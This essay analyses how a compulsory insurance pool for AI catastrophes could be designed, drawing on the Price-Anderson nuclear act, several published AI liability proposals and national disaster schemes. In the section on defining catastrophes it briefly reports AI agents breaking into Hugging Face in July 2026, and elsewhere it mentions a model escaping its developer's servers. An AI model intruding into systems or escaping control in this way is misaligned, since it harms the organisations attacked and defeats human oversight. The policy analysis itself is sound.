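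If victims of an AI catastrophe would get government relief anyway, Congress is choosing whether taxpayers or developers pay for it. That gives a legislator a better argument for the pool than compassion for hypothetical victims. The argument is weaker where relief would be small or slow, because the pool would then save taxpayers less and mainly benefit victims.

### The nuclear bargain of 1957

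The Price-Anderson Act is the closest existing model for a compulsory AI pool. Congress passed it in 1957 because it wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, and the companies were afraid that one accident would bankrupt them. A government study that year had estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would provide only $60 million of liability cover per plant.

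Under the act, operators of large reactors had to buy the full $60 million of insurance. The government promised to pay the next $500 million, and nobody could be liable for more than the combined $560 million. So the companies knew the most they could lose, and the public had a guaranteed source of compensation, though the $560 million was only 8% of the study's estimate of property damage.

Operators paid the government a fee for its promise. Trout explains that the fee was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

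The insurance also covers anyone else who turns out to be liable, such as the company that built the reactor. Victims can therefore claim on one set of policies without first working out whose mistake caused the accident. In 1966 Congress made claims easier still. If the regulator declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies must give up most of their legal defences, and victims do not have to prove negligence.

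### How the nuclear operators came to insure one another

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. It introduced a retrospective premium, a payment that members owe only after a loss. If an accident used up the private insurance, every operator would owe up to $5 million for each of its reactors, no matter whose reactor had failed. The government's share shrank as new plants opened. By late 1982 the scheme included 80 reactors and could raise $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, that covered the full $560 million, and the government's share fell to zero.

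The layers have since grown a great deal. These are the figures in 2026:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a joint venture of insurance companies | $500 million for each site |
| Retrospective premiums | Every operator, for each of its reactors | About $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% for legal costs |
| Losses above both layers | Nobody automatically | Congress must consider what further compensation to provide |

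With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two funded layers total roughly $16 billion, which is also the liability cap. An operator owes at most about $25 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full retrospective premium would take more than six years. Operators pay nothing for this layer in years without a large accident, which is probably one reason they have tolerated it for half a century.

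### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers quickly paid living expenses to families who had left their homes, and in 1981 they agreed to a $25 million settlement with local residents and businesses. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. The private insurance easily covered this, so the other operators paid no retrospective premiums and have paid none since.

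The regulator decided that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". People who blamed later illnesses on the radiation therefore had to prove their cases under the ordinary rules, and about 2,000 of them eventually lost. The act covers harm to other people, not damage to the reactor itself, so the plant's owner had to find about $1 billion to clean up the site.

The rest of the industry suffered even though it was not billed. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, and the operators founded INPO that December. The blogger Reddy attributes INPO's founding partly to the operators' fear of paying for one another's accidents, but a payment of $5 million per reactor was small compared with the cost of a nuclear plant. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for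 regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of INPO's advisory board, gives the more convincing explanation that operators realised one bad performer could destroy public confidence in all of them.

### Seven decades of renewals

Congress gave the act an expiry date and has renewed it each time, although not always punctually.

| Year | Main change | New expiry date |
| --- | --- | --- |
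| 1957 | $60 million of private cover and $500 million from the government | 1967 |
| 1965–66 | Companies lose most defences after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence | 1977 |
| 1975 | Retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per reactor | 1987 |
| 1988 | Premiums rise to $63 million per reactor, with later adjustments for inflation | 2002 |
| 2003 | Short extension for power plants | End of 2003 |
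| 2005 | Yearly maximum payment rises from $10 million to $15 million per reactor | End of 2025 |
| 2024 | Forty-year extension | End of 2065 |

The act has lapsed three times: for about a year from August 1987, for about half a year from August 2002, and for more than a year and a half from the end of 2003. None of the lapses ended cover for existing reactors, because an expiry date only stops the government from extending the scheme to new ones. An AI pool could copy this rule, but it would be harder to apply. A reactor runs for decades under one licence, while a developer may replace its best model within months. Someone would have to decide whether to treat each new model like an existing reactor or a new one.

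### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics have called the act a subsidy from the beginning. The cap shifts the risk of accidents costing more than $16 billion from operators to victims or taxpayers, and operators pay them nothing for bearing it. Without the cap, an operator would have to insure against such accidents or put its own assets at risk.

The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are, which nobody knows well, and estimates of it have differed more than thirtyfold. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the 1988 rules. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

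The cap looks like a subsidy, but probably a modest one if very large accidents are as rare as the industry believes. The act's defenders point out that the government has never paid a claim for an accident at a commercial power plant, but a guarantee can be worth a lot to its holder even if it is never used. A better defence is that a utility without the act might go bankrupt long before it had paid $16 billion, so the pool may provide more compensation than unlimited liability would.

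When the Supreme Court upheld the cap on nuclear liability in 1978, it accepted a lower court's finding that two planned power stations would probably not have been built without the cap. Congress therefore had something the nuclear industry badly needed, and could ask for compulsory insurance in return. AI developers have already built their products and raised their money without a cap, so Congress has less to offer them.

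### What the AI proposals would set up

Trout's plan for liability and insurance borrows most directly from the nuclear law. The developer alone would be liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Victims would not have to prove fault, though a developer could still argue that a claimant had caused the harm or had failed to limit it. Lawmakers could define such events by their cost, the technical failure behind them, or what they damage, such as critical infrastructure.

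Trout would also cap liability, because insurers could not offer affordable cover for an unlimited amount. A cap need not encourage carelessness, since a developer's assets already limit what it can lose. If the cap is well above those assets and the developer must insure up to it, more money is at stake than before. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful, and expects it would only make developers do less.

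Making the developer alone liable also saves insurers from paying for the same catastrophe under hundreds of other companies' policies. But it frees those companies from liability, which is easier to accept when a model escapes from its developer's own servers than when an electricity company connects a model to the grid without testing it. Trout responds that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

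In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout compares two kinds of mandate. A broad mandate would require many developers and business users to buy perhaps $100 million of cover each, with many exclusions. Insurers would compete to sell this cover, but little else would change. The mandate he prefers would apply only to a few frontier developers, require limits of about $2 billion or more, and forbid the usual exclusions for risks such as biological weapons and critical infrastructure failures.

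Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, whereas a typical cyber policy costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit. At those prices, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. He expects that nobody would sell much more than $500 million of cover, so the government would have to get a new insurer set up. It could encourage the developers to form a mutual while threatening to create a joint underwriting association, in which the state makes insurance companies share a risk that none of them wants. Trout expects the association to charge more, which would give developers a reason to choose the mutual.

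Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also favour a mutual. It would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research, which are services members could use even in years without a catastrophe. Trout is sceptical of a plain compensation fund like the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. A fixed tax on each barrel of oil pays for most of that fund, so careful companies pay the same rate as careless ones. He thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

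*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a three-tier system in which the pool has a different role. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover extreme events. This pool would pay out often enough for its members to see some return on their money. But the public would carry the catastrophe risk, which a compulsory catastrophe pool is supposed to make developers pay for.

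*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for all the harm it caused, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the customers of a failed one. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated roughly from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. The plan doesn't require a fund to be set up in advance, but developers might form a mutual insurer to cover what they could owe.

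Normally a developer would have to exhaust its own assets before its rivals paid anything. Friedman would consider exceptions, for instance if the developer were close to a safety breakthrough or if a less careful foreign company might buy what was left of it. Rivals could then make their payments as loans. Such an exception would weaken support for the pool, because a developer might have to lend money to a competitor that had just caused a disaster and was still taking the lender's customers. Friedman also notes that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. Rivals will rarely have to pay if courts rarely hold developers liable.

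In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that insurers should do the safety checks that several bills would give to private auditors. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that is too lenient loses its own money. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers could pay, but it would not have to judge the models itself. Weil limits this scheme to losses that private capital can bear. If a catastrophe were large enough, the insurer, like the developer, could not pay the full damages, so the chance of such a catastrophe would hardly affect its premiums.

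In Trout's other plan from 2024, the government is the insurer. Every developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would pay a fee for each training run. The government would then indemnify the developer against disasters too large for private insurance. Only a government could make such a promise, but opponents could easily say it makes taxpayers guarantee the AI industry.

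Some of the money could also come from investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors deposit money in a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly sum, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the deposit goes towards the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

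Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as

expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss),

where the expected loss is a share of the money deposited. They assume that investors expect to lose 2% a year and demand a multiple of 4 to 6 for such an unfamiliar risk, which makes the coupon 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most one-twentieth of the $10 billion catastrophe in the example, at five to seven times the expected loss. Investors may also want extra because an AI catastrophe would probably hit their technology shares on the same day. The advantage is that the money is already there when the catastrophe happens, so nobody has to collect it from a failing developer.

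| Proposal | Members | Trigger | Limit | Layers and state role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trout: strict, exclusive liability | Frontier developers | Critical AI Occurrence | Cap well above developers' assets | Pooled private insurance or a mutual; the state assigns liability and compels cover |
| Trout: government indemnity | Developers above a compute threshold | Disaster that private insurers can't cover | What the government can pay | The state is the insurer and charges for each training run |
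| Trout: narrow, deep mandate | A few frontier developers | Named catastrophic risks | About $2 billion or more | Mutual or joint underwriting association; the state bars captives |
| *Reinsuring AI* | Frontier developers | Differs by tier | Differs by tier | Private insurance, then an industry pool, then federal reinsurance |
| Friedman | All frontier developers | Damages above what the responsible developer can pay | What its rivals can pay | Rivals' payments on top of any insurance; the state sets the shares |
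| Weil | Frontier developers | Developer's liability for harm | Minimum cover set by the state | Private insurance, with shared liability and a backstop possible above it |
| Reti and Weil | Perhaps five large developers | Court award, measurable event or industry-wide loss total | $350 million to $500 million at first | Investors' deposits; the state could make the bonds a licence condition |

Most of these plans could be combined. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a dedicated mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops may all be necessary for the largest risks. Legislators would still have to settle several questions on which the plans differ or give little detail, and each choice would attract some supporters to the pool and drive others away.

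### Narrow or broad membership

A pool with few members is easier to inspect and faces less opposition. If every business that uses AI also had to join, legislators would hear complaints from small businesses, such as bakeries, as well as from a few rich companies, and the small businesses would get more sympathy. They would also bring many small claims, which would distract the insurer from catastrophes.

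A narrow pool has few members to share its losses. If five developers had to provide the nuclear scheme's $16 billion through equal premiums charged after a disaster, each would owe $3.2 billion. The richest could pay that, but one with only $1 billion in assets would go bankrupt. A promise to pay later is worth no more than the assets of the company making it, which is a good reason to collect at least some of the money in advance.

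A narrow pool also needs a threshold for who must join. Developers just below it would avoid the cost, and members would lobby to lower it so that their smaller rivals had to pay too. Any fixed threshold will go out of date. Friedman gives the example of a threshold based on a model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training), which would miss dangerous models once developers learned to make them smaller. A regulator could revise the threshold every year. It could also scale the required cover to a developer's size so that a growing company doesn't face the whole cost at once.

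### Allowing or barring captives

If the law let developers insure through their own captives, the largest ones would have much less reason to oppose it, because they could meet the requirement by moving their own money into a subsidiary. In the earlier example where contributions depended on revenue, A and B paid $140 million of the pool's $200 million a year. If they used captives instead, C, D and E would have combined expected losses of $120 million but contribute only $60 million, so the pool would have to double what it charged them. C would then pay $60 million for cover worth $40 million and would switch from supporting the pool to opposing it.

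Trout would bar pure captives for similar reasons. He expects that allowing them would leave the rest of the industry without affordable cover and do little to make the largest developers safer. He is probably right, but with captives barred, the bill's richest opponents would get nothing from it. A possible compromise is a large deductible. For instance, A's captive could pay the first $2 billion of any loss A caused, and the pool would cover only the rest. A would pay less into the pool but would still lose a lot of its own money if it were careless.

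### Foreign and open-weight developers

Domestic members will object to a pool that leaves out their foreign competitors. A country can make foreign companies join as a condition of doing business there. The United States already does something similar with shipping. It requires the owner of any vessel over 300 gross tons, foreign or domestic, to show that they could pay for an oil spill before the vessel uses American waters. The same approach could work for a foreign developer that sells access to its model to American customers or through American cloud companies.

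It would not work for a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights (the learned parameters), because anyone can then download and run the model without dealing with the developer again. Such a developer may have no American assets or customers. If its model causes a catastrophe in the United States, the pool can either pay the victims or reject their claims.

In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured drivers with money from a levy on motor insurers, so insured drivers pay for uninsured ones. Most drivers barely notice the cost, but five developers would certainly notice if they had to pay for a $10 billion catastrophe caused by a foreign competitor outside the pool. Refusing to compensate the victims would also be hard to defend, since their injuries would be just as serious as those caused by a member. The pool could keep its members' support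 more easily if the government paid for harm caused by non-members, although taxpayers would then bear a risk they cannot control.

Domestic developers who publish weights could join the pool like other developers, but their risk would be harder to price. The developer can't withdraw the model after release, and other people can remove its safeguards. Under Weil's scheme, the insurer would reassess a developer that decided to release weights. Harm might come years later, when the developer has stopped paying premiums or has closed. The pool could deal with this by charging a single premium at release to cover all the later years.

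A high charge might prevent some releases. Researchers and start-ups that rely on free models would then see the pool, with some reason, as a way for large companies to get rid of cheap competition. To keep their support, lawmakers could exempt models below a certain level of ability, as long as the exemption didn't cover models as dangerous as those of the pool's members.

### Choosing what counts as a catastrophe

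Three Mile Island, still the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power, did not meet the Price-Anderson Act's definition of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. An AI pool would have the same problem if it refused to pay after an event that most people considered a catastrophe. A lower threshold would reduce that risk, but it would also bring more frequent claims, and members would soon be paying for ordinary insurance as well.

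A pool could wait to pay until a court decides who was responsible. This is usually the most accurate method, but victims might wait years for their money. It could instead pay after a measurable event, which is faster but may reward the wrong claims if the measure is poor. Or it could pay once AI losses across the industry passed a certain total. Nobody would then have to prove which developer's model was to blame, but each developer would have less to lose from its own mistakes. Reti and Weil suggest combining these methods, so that money moves into a protected account after a measurable event and a court later approves its release. A pool might be wise to release some of that money immediately for living expenses, as the insurers did at Three Mile Island.

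The definition also determines whether the pool learns from near misses. OpenAI's agents did far less than $10 billion of damage when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a trigger based only on cost would exclude the incident. Trout's definition, which includes events that could easily have caused a catastrophe, might cover it. A pool would have little to pay after such an event, but it could use the same definition to require an investigation.

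### Losses too large for any pool

A pool is useful for catastrophes that are too large for one developer to cover but small enough for an industry or a government. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to Weil. That is about a thousand times what the nuclear pool could pay, and no group of developers could compensate the public for a man-made disease on that scale. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

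The government is the obvious candidate to cover losses above the pool's limit, since developers would run out of assets and victims would otherwise bear the rest. Some industry officials have already called for a federal liability backstop, according to Hindustan Times. A backstop would please both developers and potential victims, but it would also revive the nuclear industry's argument about subsidies, this time with far less evidence about how likely the losses are.

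Weil would make developers pay for some of this risk before a catastrophe happens. After a near miss, a court could award punitive damages based on the catastrophe the developer nearly caused. Trout objects to an earlier version of the idea, in which courts would add such damages in cases of harm correlated with an uninsurable catastrophe. He thinks this might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that juries' estimates of the risk would vary so much that developers might rather spend their money on lawyers than on safety. Developers would also find punitive damages harder to budget for than a yearly contribution, so including them in the bill that creates the pool could reduce the industry's support for it.

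Whatever limit lawmakers choose, they should tell the public about it from the start. After a $100 billion catastrophe, a pool with $10 billion could pay only ten cents on the dollar, and people who had expected full compensation would feel cheated. The nuclear law states its limit and requires Congress to consider further compensation if losses from an accident exceed it, but doesn't require Congress to provide any.

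## Setting what members pay and when

Lawmakers could raise $200 million a year from five developers in many ways. If nobody changes their behaviour in response, the choice greatly affects which developers lose from the pool, but not how much the industry loses overall. Timing also matters, because a yearly bill irritates members for decades, while a bill sent after a catastrophe may reach some of them when they can't pay it.

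### Charging by revenue or charging everyone the same

In the first five-developer example, each developer had expected losses of $40 million a year, but A paid $80 million and E only $10 million because contributions depended on revenue. If the pool charged each developer $40 million instead, cover would still save D and E less than it saves the others, because D has only $5 billion in assets and E has $1 billion.

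| Developer | What cover saves it ($m a year) | Payoff if charged by revenue ($m a year) | Payoff if all pay $40m ($m a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| B | 40 | −20 | 0 |
| C | 40 | +10 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| E | 4 | −6 | −36 |
| All five | 144 | −56 | −56 |

The total stays at −$56 million under any formula because some member has to provide the money that D and E could not have paid their victims.

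Equal contributions remove A's and B's reason to complain but turn D and E into opponents. D and E can afford fewer lobbyists, but their complaint is more persuasive. E would pay 4% of its assets every year and could say that Congress had written a law to protect rich companies from new competitors.

### When some developers are more dangerous

Equal contributions match expected losses in that example only because the risks are equal. In the other example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe ranged from 0.1% for A to 0.7% for E. Here are the payoffs under three formulas that each raise $200 million.

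| Developer | Expected loss ($m a year) | What cover saves it ($m a year) | Payoff if charged by risk | Payoff if all pay $40m | Payoff if charged by revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | −30 | −70 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | −20 | −40 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| D | 60 | 30 | −30 | −10 | +10 |
| E | 70 | 7 | −63 | −33 | −3 |
| All five | 200 | 107 | −93 | −93 | −93 |

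Charging by risk is the only one of these formulas under which no developer pays for the risk another creates. It is also the hardest on E, which would owe $70 million a year, or 7% of its assets, and might have to close or sell itself to a rival. Some supporters of the pool would call that a success, since E can't afford to pay for the risk it creates, but E's investors and employees would disagree.

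Charging by revenue looks absurd in this example because the largest developers are assumed to be the safest. A pays eight times its expected loss, while the most dangerous developer pays almost nothing. The opposite is quite possible, since the largest developers can afford the most computing power and so may train the most dangerous models. Revenue would then be a rough measure of risk, and the last column would look more like the risk column.

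### How a flat levy weakens caution

Suppose C, in the example with equal risks, could halve its chance of causing a catastrophe by spending $15 million a year on safety. The public would avoid $20 million of expected harm, so the money would be well spent. Without a pool, C would pay for the whole catastrophe itself, which would give it good reason to spend the $15 million. A pool that charged by risk would give it the same reason, because its contribution would fall by $20 million.

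If all five pay the same, however, they also share the saving. C's contribution falls by only $4 million, while the safety measure costs it $15 million, so the flat levy creates moral hazard: C is better off without the measure. A $2 billion deductible, like the one suggested earlier for A's captive, would raise C's gain from the measure to about $7 million a year, still less than half its cost.

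A flat levy does less damage to the incentives of a developer that was already judgment-proof. Without a pool, E would save only $2 million a year by halving its risk, because it has only $1 billion to lose. Under a flat levy that shared out the savings, it would save twice as much, $4 million. So flat levies mostly weaken the caution of rich developers, who had strong reasons to be careful before the pool. E would save the full $20 million only if the pool charged by risk, which is probably the best argument for charging that way.

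The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose fixed tax was 9 cents a barrel for several years, has the same problem. But the company responsible for a spill stays liable up to a legal limit, and the fund can try to recover its costs from that company, so a careless company can still lose money.

An AI pool could also pay victims first and then reclaim part of the money from the developer at fault. This would restore some of C's caution but little of E's, because the pool could never reclaim more than E owned. It would also remove some of the protection that gives members a reason to accept the pool.

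### Pricing a risk that nobody can measure

To charge developers by risk, the pool has to estimate each developer's risk, and insurers have almost no relevant losses to base an estimate on. A developer that pays twice as much as its rival will demand to know why, and the pool won't be able to justify the difference very well.

Rough classes may be easier to defend than precise-looking estimates. Spain's state catastrophe insurer uses them. Its current tariff, in BOE's *Resolución de 30 de diciembre de 2025* (2025), an order in the official gazette, sets yearly rates for each kind of property:

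| Property | Yearly charge per €100,000 of insured value |
| --- | --- |
| Homes | €7 |
| Offices | €12 |
| Shops, factories and other businesses | €18 |
| Dams | €76 |
| Tunnels and mines | €125 |
| Marinas | €163 |

A marina pays about 23 times the rate of a house, but two houses pay the same rate even if one stands beside a river that floods and the other on a hill. The classes are based on differences in risk that anyone can see, and leave out finer ones that would start arguments between neighbours.

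An AI pool could similarly sort developers by things an inspector can check, such as how much computing power they use for training, whether they publish model weights, and whether outside testers can examine their models before release. Developers would then try to qualify for a cheaper class, which is useful if that requires better security but not if they only have to describe their models differently.

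Charging by risk also partly undoes the insurance. If evaluators found that E alone was dangerous, as in the earlier example based on Hirshleifer's work, its contribution would rise from $40 million to $200 million. E would still be insured against the catastrophe, but not against this increase, so it would have a reason to avoid the evaluators.

The pool could reduce this problem by charging members for what they can change, such as weak security or skipped tests, and sharing the cost of dangers they could not have known about. It could also give a discount to any developer that allowed thorough testing, whatever the results. Deciding what a developer could have known would be difficult and would take the pool's lawyers a lot of time.

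Natural disaster schemes encourage precautions in several ways that do not depend on a precise price. Brookings' *Public natural catastrophe reinsurance*, an article on research by the New York University economist Adam Solomon, gives examples from three countries. Australia's cyclone pool offers standard discounts for strengthened roofs and protected windows. Britain's Flood Re pays up to £10,000 per claim for improvements that make a house more resistant to flooding. France can impose higher deductibles on residents of towns that have not adopted a prevention plan.

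### Cross-subsidies that have lasted

Spain has run its scheme for more than seventy years. The Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros covers floods, earthquakes and certain other extraordinary events, and anyone who buys an ordinary property policy pays its surcharge automatically. About 80% of homes have the cover, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes, a network of public disaster insurers. Insurance Journal (2024), citing an analysis by the ratings agency Morningstar DBRS, reported that the Consorcio receives no public funding.

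The October 2024 floods around Valencia were the Consorcio's largest loss ever. In *The Floods Caused by the Cut-off Low in October–November 2024*, its director, Rodríguez-Ponga Salamanca (2025), writes that it paid out as much in one year as in the previous twelve. She describes the disaster as a challenge for its managers rather than its finances. By August 24, 2026, the Consorcio had paid €4.58 billion, according to La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish prime minister's office. The Consorcio's magazine, Consorseguros, put the likely final cost at around €4.8 billion.

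The Consorcio could pay because it had accumulated €10.3 billion by the end of 2023, and it still had about €7.1 billion after the floods. Moderate claims in earlier years had allowed the reserve to grow significantly (BOE, 2018). The tariff of December 2025, fourteen months after the floods, still charged homeowners the same €7 for each €100,000 of cover. A few more disasters of this size would strain the reserve, however. Morningstar DBRS warned in a second Insurance Journal (2024) article that more frequent and severe catastrophes could test the funding system if the reserve fell to critical levels.

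France has had more trouble with its prices. Since 1982, every property policy there has carried a natural catastrophe surcharge, set at the same percentage of the premium nationwide. Private insurers can pass much of the risk to the Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR), a state-owned reinsurer with a government guarantee. The surcharge on home and business policies began at 5.5%, reached 12% by 2000 and stayed there for about 25 years while the cost of floods and droughts rose.

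CCR lost money on its insurance business for eight years in a row. A report on Vie publique, a French government information site, describes CCR's provision for bad years as running out. On January 1, 2025, the government raised the surcharge to 20%, so someone with a €300 premium now pays €60 towards the scheme instead of €36. A report to the economy minister, also on Vie publique, describes the increase as necessary to rebuild CCR's reserves.

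The effect was quick, with CCR's turnover rising by 51.9% in 2025 to €1.878 billion and its insurance business making a profit of €130 million, according to Atlas Magazine's *Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR)* (2026). Rebuilding the reserves may still take ten years, and the report on CCR's finances says that stress tests leave some doubt about whether the scheme can last. France's experience suggests that voters will tolerate a large percentage increase if the bill is small, but that a government may wait until the reserve is nearly gone before asking them to pay more if a state guarantee backs the scheme.

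Britain's Flood Re, which opened in 2016, has a narrower purpose. It lets home insurers pass on the flood risk of their most exposed customers for a price based on the home's property-tax band rather than its flood risk. A levy on all home insurers, and so in effect on nearly all their customers, covers the difference. The levy started at £180 million a year and fell to £135 million in 2022.

Flood Re is supposed to close in 2039, after which insurers would charge for flood risk directly. It excludes homes built since 2009 so that cheap insurance does not encourage building on flood plains. Supporters can call the subsidy temporary because it has a closing date. But the owners of risky homes will have had 23 years to get used to it, and they will probably lobby for an extension.

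In all three schemes, the payment is small and included in a bill people already pay. Most payers are also covered, and they regularly see the schemes pay someone. A pool with five members has none of these advantages, and A's executives will notice an $80 million payment.

Lawmakers could copy part of the European approach by collecting the money as a surcharge on AI customers. If the five developers had combined sales of $100 billion a year, a 0.2% surcharge would raise the pool's $200 million, and someone with a $20 monthly subscription would pay 4 cents a month. The surcharge would attract less political attention than five large contributions. But it would also be a flat levy, with the effects on caution described above, and customers can do very little to make a model safer.

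Solomon thinks it is politically feasible to start with cross-subsidies and gradually move towards charging existing residents for their risk. He also lists risk-based pricing among the features that the most durable systems share. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because Spain and Norway, which he counts among the most stable programmes with compulsory membership, both have cross-subsidies. Compulsion seems to matter more than accurate prices for keeping a scheme alive, though accurate prices may be better at keeping people out of danger.

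### California's risk-priced earthquake cover

The California Earthquake Authority comes closer to charging by risk. California created it in 1996, after large losses from the Northridge earthquake led many insurers to stop selling new home policies in the state. The Authority's prices vary with a home's location, age and construction, so an old brick house near a fault costs much more to insure than a new wooden one far away.

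Homeowners can refuse the cover, and only about one insured home in eight has earthquake insurance, down from around a third in the mid-1990s. Price is one reason, but the policies also have high deductibles, often 10% or 15% of the value of the house, and some owners presumably expect government help after a disaster. The Spanish figure of 80% is likewise a poor measure of how much people like the price, because a Spaniard who insures a home cannot decline the catastrophe cover.

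Californians who dislike the Authority's price don't buy its insurance, so the Authority can charge by risk without much of a political fight. A developer that dislikes its price in a compulsory AI pool can't leave, so it has to persuade the legislature to change the price or abolish the pool. Risk pricing may therefore cause more political trouble in a compulsory pool than California's experience suggests.

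### Collecting before or after the loss

A pool can save money in advance, bill its members after a catastrophe, or borrow after one and repay the debt through surcharges. Nuclear operators rely mainly on promising to pay a retrospective premium, and the US terrorism insurance programme can recover federal payments through surcharges on policyholders. The following table applies each method to the $10 billion loss in the equal-risk example, divided into five equal shares.

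| | Reserve | Retrospective premium | Borrowing repaid by surcharges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost in a quiet year | $40 million per member | Nothing, unless members must provide security | Nothing, or a fee for guaranteed credit |
| Cost after the loss | Whatever the reserve lacks | $2 billion per member | About $130 million a year per member for 30 years |
| Who could raid it | Legislators who need cash, or members who want lower contributions | Nobody, because there is no money yet | Nobody, though legislators can promise more than the pool could borrow |
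| Who may be unable to pay | Hardly anyone, once the reserve is full | E, and any member whose sales collapse | Members that fail during the 30 years |

A reserve's main weakness is that it takes so long to build. At $200 million a year, the pool would need fifty years to save $10 billion without interest, and there is a 63% chance that at least one member would cause a catastrophe before then. If the reserve earned 3% a year, it would take 31 years, and the chance would still be about 46%. The pool should at least not pay tax on what it saves. Florida's Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state reinsurer for home insurers, accumulates its premiums free of federal income tax, which is one advantage it has over a private insurer.

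A full reserve is also politically vulnerable. After twenty years without a large claim, the pool would hold $4 billion or more, and members would ask why they were still paying. A legislature with a budget deficit might want to spend the money on other things.

The retrospective premium avoids both problems, but E could not pay its $2 billion share. The other members might also be less able to pay than they appear, because customers could leave every AI developer after a catastrophe, just as the bills arrive. Spreading the payments over several years would help the members, but victims would have to wait unless the pool borrowed.

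Borrowing lets the pool pay victims quickly and spread the cost over many years. At 5% interest over thirty years, the terms Florida's fund has assumed in its planning, a $10 billion debt would cost members $650 million a year, or $19.5 billion in all. Companies founded after the catastrophe would also have to help pay for it, and they would have good reason to object.

Guaranteed credit can be expensive even if the pool never uses it. In 2008, Florida's fund paid Berkshire Hathaway $224 million for a promise to buy $4 billion of the fund's bonds if hurricane losses reached a certain level. At the same rate, a $10 billion guarantee would cost $560 million, nearly three times the pool's yearly contributions. A guarantee would normally be cheaper, because markets were in crisis in 2008, but a pool for AI catastrophes would have trouble finding a lender at any normal price.

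In *Public Private Partnership in Catastrophe Risk Management*, Boyer, Glenzer and colleagues compare collecting money for Florida hurricane insurance before a loss with collecting it afterward. They say economists would usually advise collecting first, because people who pay for their own risk have a reason to reduce it. Collecting later keeps premiums lower at first, but it shifts costs from high-risk owners to low-risk ones and from the present to the future, and it leaves more room for political interference. They also see a case for some borrowing, because holding enough capital for a once-in-500-years disaster can be wasteful when most of that money might sit unused for centuries.

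### What Florida's legislators did

Florida has tried almost every combination of these methods. The state created its Hurricane Catastrophe Fund in 1993 and made home insurers buy reinsurance from it. In 2002 it created Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, a state insurer for people who could not find private cover. If either runs short of money, it can borrow and repay the debt with surcharges called assessments.

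Many people whose homes were not damaged also pay these surcharges. Medders and Nicholson (2017), in *Florida's State Wind Pools*, explain that the Hurricane Fund can charge most property and casualty policies, including car insurance, up to 6% of the premium for one year's losses and 10% for all years combined. In 2016 the fund estimated that a once-in-250-years hurricane season would require a surcharge of only 0.5%, because drivers and shopkeepers would share the cost with homeowners.

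A legislature may also spend public money to reduce what people are charged after a disaster, as Florida's did. Eight storms hit the state in 2004 and 2005 and caused more than $30 billion of insured losses. Insurers, including Citizens, raised their prices steeply in 2006. The legislature spent $715 million to reduce the surcharge for Citizens' 2005 losses, but policyholders still paid surcharges for both Citizens and the Hurricane Fund for years. The Hurricane Fund's surcharge started at 1% in 2007, rose to 1.3% and ended only in 2015.

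In January 2007 the legislature met in a special session to bring prices down. Medders and Nicholson (2017), in *Florida’s Public Wind Pools*, describe what it did:

- It returned Citizens' home insurance rates to their level before 2005 and froze them.
- It let people buy from Citizens without first being refused by a private insurer.
- It raised the cover available from the Hurricane Fund from less than $16 billion to more than $28 billion, so that insurers could replace expensive private reinsurance.
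- It abolished an extra charge, introduced only the year before, that was meant to build up the fund's cash.

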